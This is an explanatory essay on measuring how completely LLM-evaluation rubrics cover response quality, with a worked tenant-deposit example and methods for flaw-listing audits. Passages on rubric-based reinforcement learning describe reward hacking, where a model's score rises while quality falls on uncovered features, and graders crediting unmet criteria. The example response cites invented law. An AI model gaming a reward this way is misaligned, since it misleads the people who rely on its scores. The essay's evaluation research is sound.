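# Measuring how much of response quality a rubric's criteria cover

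## What a rubric is and how its scores go wrong

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging work that has no single right answer. AI developers mostly use analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately, rather than holistic rubrics, which produce one overall judgment. A developer gives a model an open-ended task, such as a legal question or a request for a diagnosis, and a person or another language model decides whether the response meets each criterion. These verdicts add up to a score. Anything that affects the response's quality but falls under no criterion leaves the score unchanged. A rubric's coverage is the share of what matters to quality that falls under at least one of its criteria.

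### Criteria, weights and the grader

In most recent work, every prompt has its own rubric. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals in law and finance, who wrote 1,100 questions drawn from their practice and between 10 and 30 criteria for each. Each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of a response, and it carries a whole-number weight between −10 and 10. Positive weights mark things a good response contains, and negative weights mark things it should not contain, such as a discussion of a section of the US tax code that has no bearing on the question. Writers first choose a severity level, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range.

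Experts are costly, so language models now write many rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models turn a reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a model drafts the rubric, and experts then develop the criteria and weight them from 1 to 10. For programming tasks, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, had a model explore the code as it stood before the change and write criteria weighted from 1 to 3.

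The grader is usually a language model too. The open-source framework in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) makes a separate model call for each criterion so that one verdict does not affect the next, and Gerek and colleagues withhold the criteria's weights from the grader for a similar reason. Akyürek and colleagues compared several candidate graders with experts on 101 tasks and chose o4-mini, which agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.60 against 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance).

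Write *w* for the weight of a criterion and *m* for the verdict, 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The usual score is then

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Only positive weights enter the denominator, so a response that meets every positive criterion and triggers no negative one scores 1. Penalties lower the score, possibly below zero. Rao and Callison-Burch cut each response's score off at zero, while Akyürek and colleagues do so only for a model's average. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead awards points for each error a response avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. If a rubric has 12 positive points and one criterion worth −3, an empty reply scores 0 under the usual formula and 3/15, or 0.2, under this one.

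The term "coverage" can also mislead. ResearcherBench, a benchmark for AI research assistants that Rao and Callison-Burch use as a test case, reports the weighted share of criteria met as a "coverage score". This score measures how much of the rubric a response satisfies, so a response can get full marks on a rubric that covers little of response quality.

Averaged over many prompts, rubric scores rank models. Akyürek and colleagues compared 20, and the best score was 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. A rubric score can also be the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, receives a number for each and shifts toward the kind that scored higher. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt, had GPT-4o-mini grade them against that prompt's rubric, and used the scores to update a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*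 (2026), a survey, presents this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no checkable answer. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) favour rubrics as rewards partly because a rubric is insensitive to features of a response that are unrelated to its quality. But a rubric is also insensitive to any feature that affects quality if nobody wrote it down. A model can get worse on those features during training without losing reward, which is one route to reward hacking, where the score rises while quality falls.

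### A tenant's deposit

Suppose a tenant asks a model how to recover a deposit that the landlord kept after the tenant moved out. The rubric for this prompt has four criteria.

| The response... | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| states the legal deadline for returning the deposit | 5 | yes |
| advises a written demand to the landlord | 3 | yes |
| names the small claims court as the next step | 3 | yes |
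| tells the tenant to gather photographs and the check-in inventory | 1 | no |

The response scores (5 + 3 + 3)/12, which is 11/12 or 0.92.

A housing lawyer who has not seen the rubric reads the same response and lists four flaws. It does not mention photographs or the inventory. It cites a section of housing law that does not exist. It suggests accusing the landlord of theft on social media, which could bring the tenant a defamation claim. It puts the useful advice after a page on the history of tenancy law. The criteria penalize only the first flaw, so the uncaught share (the fraction of listed flaws that no criterion penalizes) is three quarters. A second response with the same three steps but none of the other three flaws would also score 0.92.

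The 0.92 is arithmetically correct. Gerek and colleagues interpret a score of 0.8 as an estimate that a code change satisfies 80% of the importance-weighted requirements *sampled* for the task. They add that the score is neither a probability of passing tests nor a percentage of the task completed, and that raw scores are comparable only among responses graded with the same rubric.

### Four reasons for a wrong score

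When a competent reader disagrees with a rubric's score, the cause may be a missing criterion, a mistaken criterion, a bad weight or a grader's error. Only a missing criterion is a gap in coverage. The other three can also give a flawed response a high score, and an auditor who treats them all as gaps will add criteria the rubric already has.

The tenant rubric has no criterion against invented law. Adding one with a weight of −5 would cut the response's score from 11/12 to 6/12. A gap like this is hard to detect because it leaves no trace in the remaining criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deleting half the criteria from each of 60 expert-written rubrics. Five expert personas, all simulated by GPT-5.5, rated how essential each criterion was, and their ratings held steady after the deletions. The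 number of criteria fell, but only someone with the original rubric could notice that. Having a language model inspect the rubrics did not help much either. Claude Opus 4.8 had to name the fault, if any, in a mix of damaged and intact rubrics, and it recognized only 18% of the intact ones as intact.

A mistaken criterion requires the wrong thing. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports errors in the expert rubrics for 3 of 45 finance questions. One of them, on Tesla, lists a fourth-quarter automotive sales figure that an analyst identified as the third quarter's, so a response with the correct number would fail that criterion. If the tenant rubric named the wrong deadline, a response that had it right and missed only the photographs would fall from 11/12 to 6/12. Errors like these lower scores, so nobody would confuse them with a gap in coverage, but a criterion that is too loose can look like one.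 An analyst in the same paper objected that a 1% tolerance on a figure "can accept an incorrect 365-day basis" in a calculation over a fiscal year. An expert listing the response's flaws would report the wrong day count and find that the response lost no points for it, even though the rubric had a criterion for that figure.

A rubric's weights can distort its scores even when every criterion is sound. According to *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), when all criteria count equally, several minor ones can together outweigh an essential one, and overlapping ones count the same property twice. With equal weights, a response to the tenant that omits only the legal deadline and one that omits only the photographs both score 0.75. Under the original weights, they score 0.58 and 0.92.

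Aich and colleagues found that expert weights track importance weakly on average, but that 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score gave more weight to the criteria their panel thought less essential. The panel consists of GPT-5.5 personas, so this is a disagreement between human experts and a language model, and it is not clear that the experts are wrong. They also computed how much of the score a response keeps if it fails only the lowest-weighted criterion that the panel considered essential. In the expert rubrics, such a response kept 95% of the score on average. Someone who saw only the total would probably conclude that the rubric didn't cover the failure, when it had a criterion for it with very little weight.

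Suppose the response had told the tenant to "keep a record of everything" and the grader had accepted this as advice to gather photographs. The score would be 12/12, and the one flaw the rubric covers would look like one it misses. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often graders wrongly give credit like this, using the majority verdict of three stronger models as the reference. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical prompts and 19.8% on science prompts, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers treat the three reference models as better than the graders under test, but not as the truth. They also sorted the wrong credits that accumulated during training into three kinds, roughly equal in number: the grader accepts part of a compound criterion as the whole, treats something unstated as stated, or mistakes a related topic for the specific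 claim.

Graders err in the other direction too. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical evaluation, used a criterion to flag omissions. In early runs the grader marked an omission as present even when it had concluded in its own reasoning that nothing was missing. The rubric had a criterion for omissions, but the verdicts gave no usable information about them. The same grader relied on its memory to judge whether cited research was real, which suggests that a criterion against invented law would help the tenant only as far as the grader knows housing law. The choice of grader can also change total scores considerably. Rao and Callison-Burch had two graders score the same answers from OpenAI's research assistant against the same rubrics, and the scores were 0.62 and 0.77.

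A faulty criterion can be hard to distinguish from a faulty verdict. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests graders criterion by criterion, found most of them weak on criterion types such as "quality requirements" and "task completion", which have no clear line between a pass and a fail. Either a better grader or better wording might improve these verdicts. Aich and colleagues accordingly list subjective language and compound criteria as defects of the rubric.

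A score alone does not show which cause is at work. Gerek and colleagues graded 500 code changes that maintainers had accepted as correct. The mean score was 0.81, and 9.4% scored below 0.5. A change might lose a point because the rubric included a requirement the task never imposed, because the change had a real shortcoming, or because the grader's verdict was wrong. The researchers say these cannot be told apart from the distribution of scores. Someone has to check, for each flaw, whether any criterion addresses it, whether that criterion is right, how much it weighs, and whether the grader applied it correctly. A flaw counts against coverage only if no criterion addresses it.

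### What rubric writers are told about completeness

Most guidelines for rubric writers ask for full coverage. The standard phrase is "mutually exclusive, collectively exhaustive" (MECE). Akyürek and colleagues say that no criterion may repeat another and that together the criteria should be "thorough enough to cover all aspects of a perfect response". The guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) ask writers to think of everything they would put into a perfect response and write a criterion for each element. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) is stricter and requires that any response that meets all the positive criteria and triggers no negative one be a genuinely high-quality answer.

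Instructing rubric writers to make their criteria mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive (MECE) doesn't measure whether the criteria are. A reader can check mutual exclusivity by comparing the criteria with one another, but checking exhaustiveness requires comparing the rubric with something outside it. Some papers nevertheless treat the instruction as if it were a result. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, states that MECE and the rule that each criterion test one thing "ensure" that the total score faithfully reflects how much of the correct answer a model produced.

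Whoever wrote the tenant rubric could have followed the instruction in good faith. A perfect answer gives the deadline, the demand letter, the court and the evidence, and the rubric includes all of them. But it lacks criteria for the ways an answer can go wrong, which are hard to find by picturing a perfect response. Many guidelines also call for negative criteria, but a rubric writer still has to guess which errors a model will make.

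Practical limits on length also work against exhaustiveness. The two sets of human-written rubrics in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), which follow the same MECE principle, average 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert ones. Gerek and colleagues tell their rubric-writing model to aim for 8 criteria plus one for every 12 lines changed in the reference solution, up to a maximum of 60. This rule is sensible, but it sets the approximate length before anyone knows how many requirements the task has.

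Quality control rarely catches missing criteria, because reviewers mostly look at the ones that already exist. Akyürek and colleagues report that independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria in their validation study. The experts judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, but they were not asked what was missing, so a rubric could do just as well with half its criteria deleted.

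Rubrics written independently for the same task give some idea of how far a rubric can fall short of what its instructions ask for. Gerek and colleagues had their model write three rubrics for each of 100 programming tasks, using identical instructions. Scores for the same code change differed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another, and the variation between rubrics was about four times the variation from grading repeatedly with the same rubric. Three rubrics that each captured all the requirements, with the right weights, would have agreed much more closely. However, the differences reflect mistaken criteria and inconsistent weights as well as omissions, and they come from one model writing rubrics for programming tasks.

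*DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents write software documentation, measures how much its rubrics cover. It compares them with criteria collected independently from the software's maintainers. Weighted by priority, the rubrics covered 0.892 of the maintainers' criteria. In a separate check, the grader matched human verdicts on 310 of 330 criteria, so a reader can tell roughly how much error comes from missing criteria and how much from grading. The comparison with maintainers includes only 21 items, and the maintainers' lists may also be incomplete.

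## What rubric coverage is a share of

The 0.892 reported for *DoGBench* is a share of the criteria that the software's maintainers supplied. If the researchers had asked newcomers to the software instead, they would have collected a different list and probably reported a different figure. Every coverage rate depends on someone's list of what matters to quality, so two researchers can correctly measure the same rubric and report very different rates because they started from different lists.

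Call the list *X*. For each item *x* on it, let *c*(*x*) be 1 if at least one criterion addresses the item and 0 if none does. Then

$$\text{coverage of } X = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} c(x)$$

where |*X*| is the number of items. A weighted version multiplies each item by its importance and divides by the total importance, as *DoGBench* did with the maintainers' priorities.

A low rate indicates what Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, called construct underrepresentation in his 1989 chapter *Validity*. A construct is the ability or quality that testers want to measure, and a test underrepresents it by leaving out important parts, as a writing exam does if it has only grammar questions. Messick paired this with construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ because of something outside the construct. For example, a mathematics test written in difficult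 prose also measures reading. Someone who adds criteria to a rubric to fix the first problem can easily cause the second.

To say that a test underrepresents a construct, one needs a description of the construct that doesn't come from the test. For a rubric, the construct is the quality of a response, and nobody has a complete list of what that includes. Researchers instead use a list they can obtain: the requirements stated in the prompt, the criteria in a reference rubric written by experts, the flaws in actual responses, or the differences in quality that experts perceive between responses.

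### Requirements stated in the prompt

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{\text{stated requirements that some criterion checks}}{\text{stated requirements}}$$

Coverage of the stated requirements is the easiest rate to measure, since an auditor needs only the prompt and the rubric. The tenant in the earlier example asked only for a way to recover the deposit, and the rubric's criteria check for it, so the coverage is 1/1.

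A rubric can easily cover everything a prompt states because people leave most of what they need unsaid. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human-written rubric required the response to notice that the interest rate was missing and ask for it. A model-generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked. The message only requests a number, so the model-generated rubric has full coverage of what the user stated, even though it is the worse rubric.

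An auditor can add the requirements that a prompt implies, but then coverage depends on how many requirements the auditor infers. If the auditor infers from the tenant's question that any law cited must exist, coverage falls to 1/2. If the auditor also infers that the advice must not expose the tenant to a lawsuit, it falls to 1/3.

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of the ways rubrics fail, does count implied requirements. Three experts annotated each of 85 rubrics from five sources. GPT-5.2 drafted the categories from the experts' first critiques, and the experts revised them after each of four rounds, ending with eight failure modes. One of these is "Missing Criteria". To apply it, an annotator lists the prompt's core requirements, including qualities that the type of task clearly calls for, such as working code, and checks whether any criterion covers each one. A single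 uncovered requirement is enough for the label. A criterion that mentions a requirement vaguely, or gives the grader no way to check it, falls under a different failure mode.

The experts applied this label to 47.4% of the human-curated rubrics and 36.7% of the synthetic ones. These percentages count rubrics, so a rubric that omits one requirement out of twenty counts the same as one that omits nineteen. A reader can't conclude from them that human-curated rubrics cover about half of what they should.

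The comparison between the two groups is also weak. The paper does not give the number of rubrics behind each percentage, but the smallest counts that fit are 9 of 19 and 11 of 30. If those are right, the gap would close if the annotators had labeled two human-curated rubrics differently. The two groups also come from different datasets. The human-curated rubrics cover complex instructions and research questions, while the synthetic ones extend to coding and creative writing. The annotators agreed reasonably well on this label, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69.

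All of these figures come from the first version of the paper. The later version is the study in which Aich and colleagues deleted half the criteria from expert rubrics. It keeps the definition of missing criteria and adds a failure mode for badly calibrated weights. It drops the comparison of human-curated and synthetic rubrics, so the 47.4% and 36.7% should be cited only to the first version.

In that first version, Qi and colleagues also tried to detect the failures automatically on 50 held-out rubrics. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of real cases it finds. For missing criteria, GPT-5.2 with the taxonomy in its prompt scored 0.69. Three other signals, based on how consistently models judge responses with the rubric, scored between 0.57 and 0.59. If about two fifths of the rubrics lacked a criterion, as the percentages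 above suggest, flagging every rubric would score 0.57. So those three signals probably provide little or no information about missing criteria, which is unsurprising, since models can apply an incomplete rubric consistently.

### Criteria in a reference rubric

Experts can write their own rubric for the same prompt, and an auditor can then count how many of their criteria the rubric under test also contains. If the reference has *M* criteria and the tested rubric matches *H* of them, then

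$$C_{\text{reference}} = \frac{H}{M}$$

Suppose housing lawyers write six criteria for the tenant's question. Four are also in the original rubric: the deadline, the written demand, the small claims court, and the photographs and inventory. The other two require the response to explain which deductions a landlord may lawfully make and to name a free advice service. The original rubric therefore covers 4/6, or 0.67, of the lawyers' rubric.

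Zhang and colleagues calculate this rate, which they call rubric recall, for rubrics written by language models. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets, each labeled with the response people preferred. They kept only hard cases, such as pairs in which the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long or had better formatting. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. The researchers then generated rubrics with five published methods and had the model Qwen3-30B-A3B decide whether each generated criterion matched a human one.

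| Method | Criteria per rubric | Human criteria matched (recall) | Generated criteria that match no human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

The best method, CheckEval, missed almost half of the human criteria. The researchers think it probably led because it expands high-level criteria that people have curated.

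The best generated rubrics cover about half of the reference criteria, but that may not be half of what matters, because the reference is deliberately incomplete. The annotators wrote down essential conditions without trying to be exhaustive, and the senior reviewer kept only criteria on which there was consensus. Any other criterion a model proposes counts as a "hallucination", so the last column of the table combines irrelevant criteria with sound ones that the annotators left out.

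Using an incomplete reference can also lead to wrong rankings of rubrics. Suppose that the lawyers' six criteria are complete except that none requires the cited law to exist. The original tenant rubric matches four of the six. A second rubric drops the criterion on photographs and adds one against invented law. It matches three, and its new criterion counts as hallucinated. Each rubric covers four of the seven things that matter, but the second scores lower because the reference and the first rubric both leave out invented law. Recall will tend to overstate coverage when the writers of the reference share the habits of whoever wrote the tested rubric, and will understate it when the tested rubric includes criteria the experts forgot. The recall figure alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

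The matching rule lowers the figure. Zhang and colleagues count a match only if essentially the same responses would pass both the generated criterion and the human one. A generated criterion that required "the legal deadline and the correct court" would match neither of the lawyers' two criteria, although a response that omitted the deadline would lose points under it. Recall under this rule measures how many of the experts' criteria a model reproduces, which is a stricter test than whether its criteria cover the same requirements. The matching is also uncertain, since the model's verdicts on a sample of 200 generated criteria agreed with those of human annotators 79% of the time. That rate is not corrected for chance, and because most generated criteria match nothing, two annotators could often agree just by answering "no match".

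The reference rubrics seem to contain much of what decides people's preferences. Human evaluators picked the preferred response in 92% of 100 sampled pairs with a human-written rubric, and in 61% with a Gemini-generated one. The missing criteria therefore matter, at least for choosing between the two responses in these pairs. But a rubric's recall does not predict very well how often it leads to the preferred response. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge, OpenRubric led to the preferred response in 57.8% of pairs and CheckEval in 53.8%, although CheckEval has the higher recall (also 53.8%, by coincidence).

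### Flaws in responses and differences between them

The annotators for *RubricBench* wrote their criteria without seeing any responses, so that they would not tailor the criteria to them. This has a cost. An expert who thinks only about the tenant's question may never imagine that a model would recommend accusing the landlord of theft on social media. An expert who reads the response will notice it at once. In a flaw-listing audit, experts who have not seen the rubric list the flaws they find, and the auditor counts those that fall under a criterion:

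$$C_{\text{flaws}} = \frac{\text{listed flaws that some criterion penalizes}}{\text{listed flaws}} = 1 - \text{uncaught share}$$

The housing lawyer listed four flaws in the tenant's response, and the rubric penalizes only one of them, the missing advice on photographs, so its coverage of flaws is 1/4.

This rate depends on the responses as well as the rubric. If a better model's only mistake were leaving out the photographs, the same rubric would cover all of its flaws. Across many responses, the auditor also has to decide whether to count every occurrence of a flaw or each kind of flaw once. If fifty responses cite invented law and one is too long, the invented law is either fifty of the 51 flaws or one of two. The rate also changes if flaws are weighted by severity. If the lawyer gives the invented law and the social media advice a weight of 5 each, and the photographs and the history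 of tenancy law a weight of 1 each, the rubric covers 1/12 of the total weight, or 0.08.

Flaws are also an incomplete account of quality, since a response can be better than another without the other containing an error. It might explain the small claims procedure more clearly, or anticipate what the landlord will say. Experts notice such things when they compare responses, and the auditor can ask them to name each difference that makes one response better:

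$$C_{\text{differences}} = \frac{\text{perceived differences that some criterion addresses}}{\text{perceived differences}}$$

Suppose the lawyer compares the tenant's response with the second response from the earlier example, which gives the same three steps without the invented law, the advice about social media or the page of history. The lawyer names those three differences, and no criterion addresses any of them, so coverage is 0/3. The rubric does penalize omitting the photographs, but both responses omit them, so the lawyer doesn't name that flaw as a difference.

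| What coverage is a share of | Items on the list | Items covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements stated in the prompt | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Criteria in the lawyers' reference rubric | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Flaws the lawyer listed in one response | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Differences the lawyer perceived between two responses | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |

All four figures are correct for the same four criteria, but they need not fall in this order. If the second response had included the photographs, the lawyer would have named four differences and the rubric would have covered one of them. If the first response's only flaw had been that it didn't mention lawful deductions, coverage of flaws would have been zero.

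The best list depends on what the auditor wants to know. Stated requirements are enough to check whether a rubric matches its instructions. A reference rubric shows whether a cheaper way of writing rubrics reproduces what experts would write. For a rubric that will serve as a training reward, flaws and differences seem more informative because they come from real model responses. However, both describe only the responses that experts read, and training changes how the model responds.

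Differences are harder to collect than flaws because experts often know which response they prefer without being able to say why. If they record only a choice, the auditor has no list of differences to match against the criteria and can only check whether the rubric's scores favour the same response. That check measures agreement with preferences, which depends on the weights and the grader as well as the criteria. One case from Zhang and colleagues comes close to isolating a missing criterion. Two responses to a request for advice on hydration both met every criterion in the human-written rubric, but the pair was labelled with a human preference for one of them. The preference either rested on something no criterion covered or was close to arbitrary. The model acting as judge still picked a response, for a reason that was not in the rubric.

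### Figures that look like coverage

Some published figures have a similar name or purpose but a different denominator. ResearcherBench's "coverage score", for example, divides by the rubric's total weight. The tenant's response has a coverage score of 11/12. Deleting the criterion on photographs would raise that score to 11/11 but lower coverage of the response's flaws from 1/4 to 0/4.

Grader reliability is the extent to which graders reach the same verdicts on the same criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade three AI research assistants against ResearcherBench's 931 criteria. They agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis and 14–15% of those that asked for enumeration or depth. Agreement is measured only on criteria the rubric contains, so two graders could agree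 on every verdict about the tenant's response without either recording the invented law. Conversely, a rubric could address everything important in terms so vague that graders rarely agreed.

The content validity ratio is the easiest to mistake for coverage, because content validity, in testing, means that a test's items represent the subject it is about. The industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed the ratio in 1975. A panel of experts rates each item on a test as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If *N* is the number of panelists and *n* the number who choose "essential", the ratio for that item is

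$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

An item's content validity ratio is 1 if every panelist considers the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do. Suppose five lawyers rate the four items in the tenant rubric. All five consider the deadline and the court essential, four consider the written demand essential, and three consider the photographs essential. The ratios are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and their mean is 0.70.

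The ratio measures whether a criterion belongs in the rubric, but it can't show that one is missing, such as a criterion on invented law, because the panel rates only the items it is given. Deleting the criterion on photographs would raise the mean from 0.70 to 0.87, so someone trying to improve the rubric by raising the mean would have a reason to narrow it. Lawshe's panelists could suggest further items, but the formula would not include their suggestions.

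Qi and colleagues show this in the later version of their paper, using a panel of simulated experts. When they rewrote half the criteria in each expert-written rubric so that a response could satisfy them with surface features such as keywords or length, the mean ratio fell by 2.83 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Unnecessarily rigid criteria lowered it by 2.04, and criteria that graded the wrong objective lowered it by 1.85. The falls were similar in size with a separate panel of three models from Anthropic and Google. The deletions described earlier left the mean ratio steady.

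Five of the 17 signals they tracked responded to the deletions, and four of those were counts of criteria. The fifth, a measure of how representative the criteria are, fell by 0.38, but it fell by the same amount when the criteria were rigid or easy to game, so a drop doesn't show that the rubric has a gap. Merging pairs of criteria into one raised the weighted average of their relevance by 1.50, even though the merged rubrics covered nothing new.

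## Having experts list every flaw and counting those no criterion catches

The housing lawyer's finding that no criterion caught three quarters of the flaws comes from one reader and one response. To draw conclusions about a rubric, or a way of writing rubrics, an auditor has to repeat the exercise on many responses and decide in advance what counts as a flaw and what counts as catching one. No published study seems to have run the whole audit on models' own flaws. But researchers have tried most of the steps separately, and their results suggest how to do each one.

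### Collecting the flaws

The responses should come from the model the rubric will score, since models differ in their mistakes. The auditor should draw them at random, without looking at their rubric scores. Flaws the rubric penalizes lower the score, so the flaws in high-scoring responses are mostly ones it doesn't penalize. Auditing only those responses would make almost any rubric look incomplete.

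*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project that builds rubrics for spreadsheet tasks by comparing several attempts at each task, samples for variety instead. It varies the model, its reasoning budget and the software around it, because attempts that are all strong or all weak reveal few defects in a rubric. This suits a search for gaps, but an auditor who wants to estimate the rate of flaws that no criterion catches needs a sample that resembles what the rubric will score, even if many of the responses are alike.

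The number of prompts also matters, because most rubrics apply to only one prompt. One response to each of 40 prompts tests 40 rubrics once each, so the result measures how well rubrics written by those people or that model generally cover flaws. Judging a single rubric takes many responses to its prompt.

The experts should be people who did not write the rubric, and they should not see it until they have finished listing flaws. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a list can direct what experts notice. Ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center each wrote twelve questions about papers they had authored, and a system built on the open model Mixtral-8x7B answered them. In each session, the expert first noted shortcomings freely, then worked through an inventory of known error types.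 Only one expert noticed fabricated citation details unprompted, because there were mistakes in the expert's own name. With the inventory, eight found them according to the paper's table, although its text names only five. Experts who had read the rubric would probably look for what it mentions in the same way, so the share of flaws no criterion catches would come out too low.

The same result shows that experts overlook flaws when listing them freely, and the uncaught share leaves out flaws that nobody lists. An auditor can follow the free listing with a general inventory not derived from the rubric, and record which flaws came from each step.

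It also matters who lists the flaws. In an earlier phase of the study, two domain experts and a model developer labeled the errors in 68 answers. Of the 49 distinct labels they produced, 20 came from both sides, 14 only from the developer and 15 only from the experts. In one answer, about tests of a microphone array, the developer noted missing information, while the expert also saw that the tests were in the wrong order. If developers do the audit because they are easier to recruit, the uncaught share will be based on the flaws that developers notice.

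At least two experts should read each response independently, which takes considerable time. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians compared several outputs for each case and wrote criteria for them, and a second clinician repeated the work independently. They reported a median of 18 minutes per case. At 18 minutes per response, two experts would need a combined 24 hours for 40 responses, although listing flaws may take more or less time than writing criteria.

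For each flaw, the expert marks the passage, says what is wrong and rates the severity. The rating has to come before flaws are matched to criteria, because an expert who knows that the rubric misses a flaw may be tempted to call it serious. Three levels are probably enough. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) is a method for generating rubrics that also has a language model list defects without seeing the rubric. It gives critical, major and minor criteria weights of 5, 3 and 1, and the same weights can be used for flaws.

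The auditor then merges duplicates, so that a flaw both experts found in one response counts once. This needs a rule for what counts as one flaw, because one expert may write "the legal section is wrong" where another lists four separate errors. Hasanbeig and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured how much of a benchmark's requirements their rubrics included. On a pilot of 12 tasks, they tried several ways of splitting the requirements into a list, and the choice reversed which rubrics looked more complete. When the list had every spreadsheet cell the benchmark checks, their rubrics matched 15–17% of it and simpler rubrics, written from the task and the original workbook, matched 8.5%. With another way of splitting, their rubrics matched 10–14% and the simpler ones matched 17%. A workable rule for flaws is to count as one whatever a single correction would fix. The auditor should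 settle the rule before anyone opens the rubric.

### Matching flaws to criteria

Two people who know the subject now separately compare each flaw with the rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues label the requirements in a prompt as covered, partially covered or uncovered, and the same labels work for flaws. Hasanbeig and colleagues add "contradicted" and "uncertain". "Contradicted" is needed because a rubric can reward a flaw. In one *RubricBench* case, a coding request could not be fulfilled, and a model-written rubric deducted points for "missing code" from the response that correctly refused and rewarded the one that made up a solution. An auditor should count such a flaw as uncaught and also report it separately, since adding a criterion won't fix the problem while the old one remains.

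A criterion can cover the same topic as a flaw without catching it. If the tenant rubric said only "mentions a legal deadline", a response with the wrong deadline would pass. *FinAutoRubric* applies a similarly strict standard when comparing criteria. A generated criterion matches an expert's only if it has the expected value, and three model judges decide this by majority vote.

Criteria that bundle several conditions can miss a flaw or penalize two flaws as one. Suppose a criterion is "gives the deadline or names the court". A response that omits the deadline passes if it names the court, so the criterion misses the omission. If the criterion is "gives the deadline and names the court", it catches either omission, but a response that omits both loses no more than a response that omits one. Such criteria may be common. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), the main detection model flagged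 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, as bundled. Splitting them and regrading the same responses moved scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations. The detection rate depended strongly on the model, and the researchers recommend reporting results from several models. An auditor who uses a model to match flaws to criteria should do the same.

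When the two matchers disagree, a third person decides, preferably someone with no stake in the rubric. The auditor should also publish how often the matchers agreed before any ruling, because agreement after a ruling is weak evidence of how clear the labels were. In *DoGBench*, for instance, one of the paper's authors settled disagreements in the human verdicts used to check the grader, so the reported agreement is not blinded agreement between two people. Flaws that remain in dispute can keep the label "uncertain".

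### Computing the share and its margin of error

Let *F* be the number of distinct flaws. For each flaw *f*, let *u*(*f*) be 1 if no criterion penalizes it and 0 otherwise, and let *v*(*f*) be its severity weight. Then

$$U = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f} u(f) \qquad\qquad U_{\text{severity}} = \frac{\sum_{f} v(f)\,u(f)}{\sum_{f} v(f)}$$

The simplest way to handle partly covered and uncertain flaws is to calculate each share twice, once treating them as caught and once as uncaught.

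Suppose the experts read 40 responses and list 180 distinct flaws, and no criterion penalizes 63 of them.

| Severity | Weight | Flaws | Uncaught | Uncaught share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5 | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Moderate | 3 | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Minor | 1 | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| All | | 180 | 63 | 35% |

The unweighted share of uncaught flaws is 63/180, or 35%. Weighting by severity raises it to (75 + 54 + 30)/420, or 38%, and weights of 10, 3 and 1 would raise it to 41%. The weighted share depends on the choice of weights and can hide the most important result in the table, that the rubric misses half of the severe flaws. If 27 of the 117 flaws counted as caught were only partly covered, the unweighted share could be as high as 90/180, or 50%.

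If the 180 flaws were independent of one another, the usual 95% interval for a proportion would be

$$0.35 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{180}} = 0.35 \pm 0.07$$

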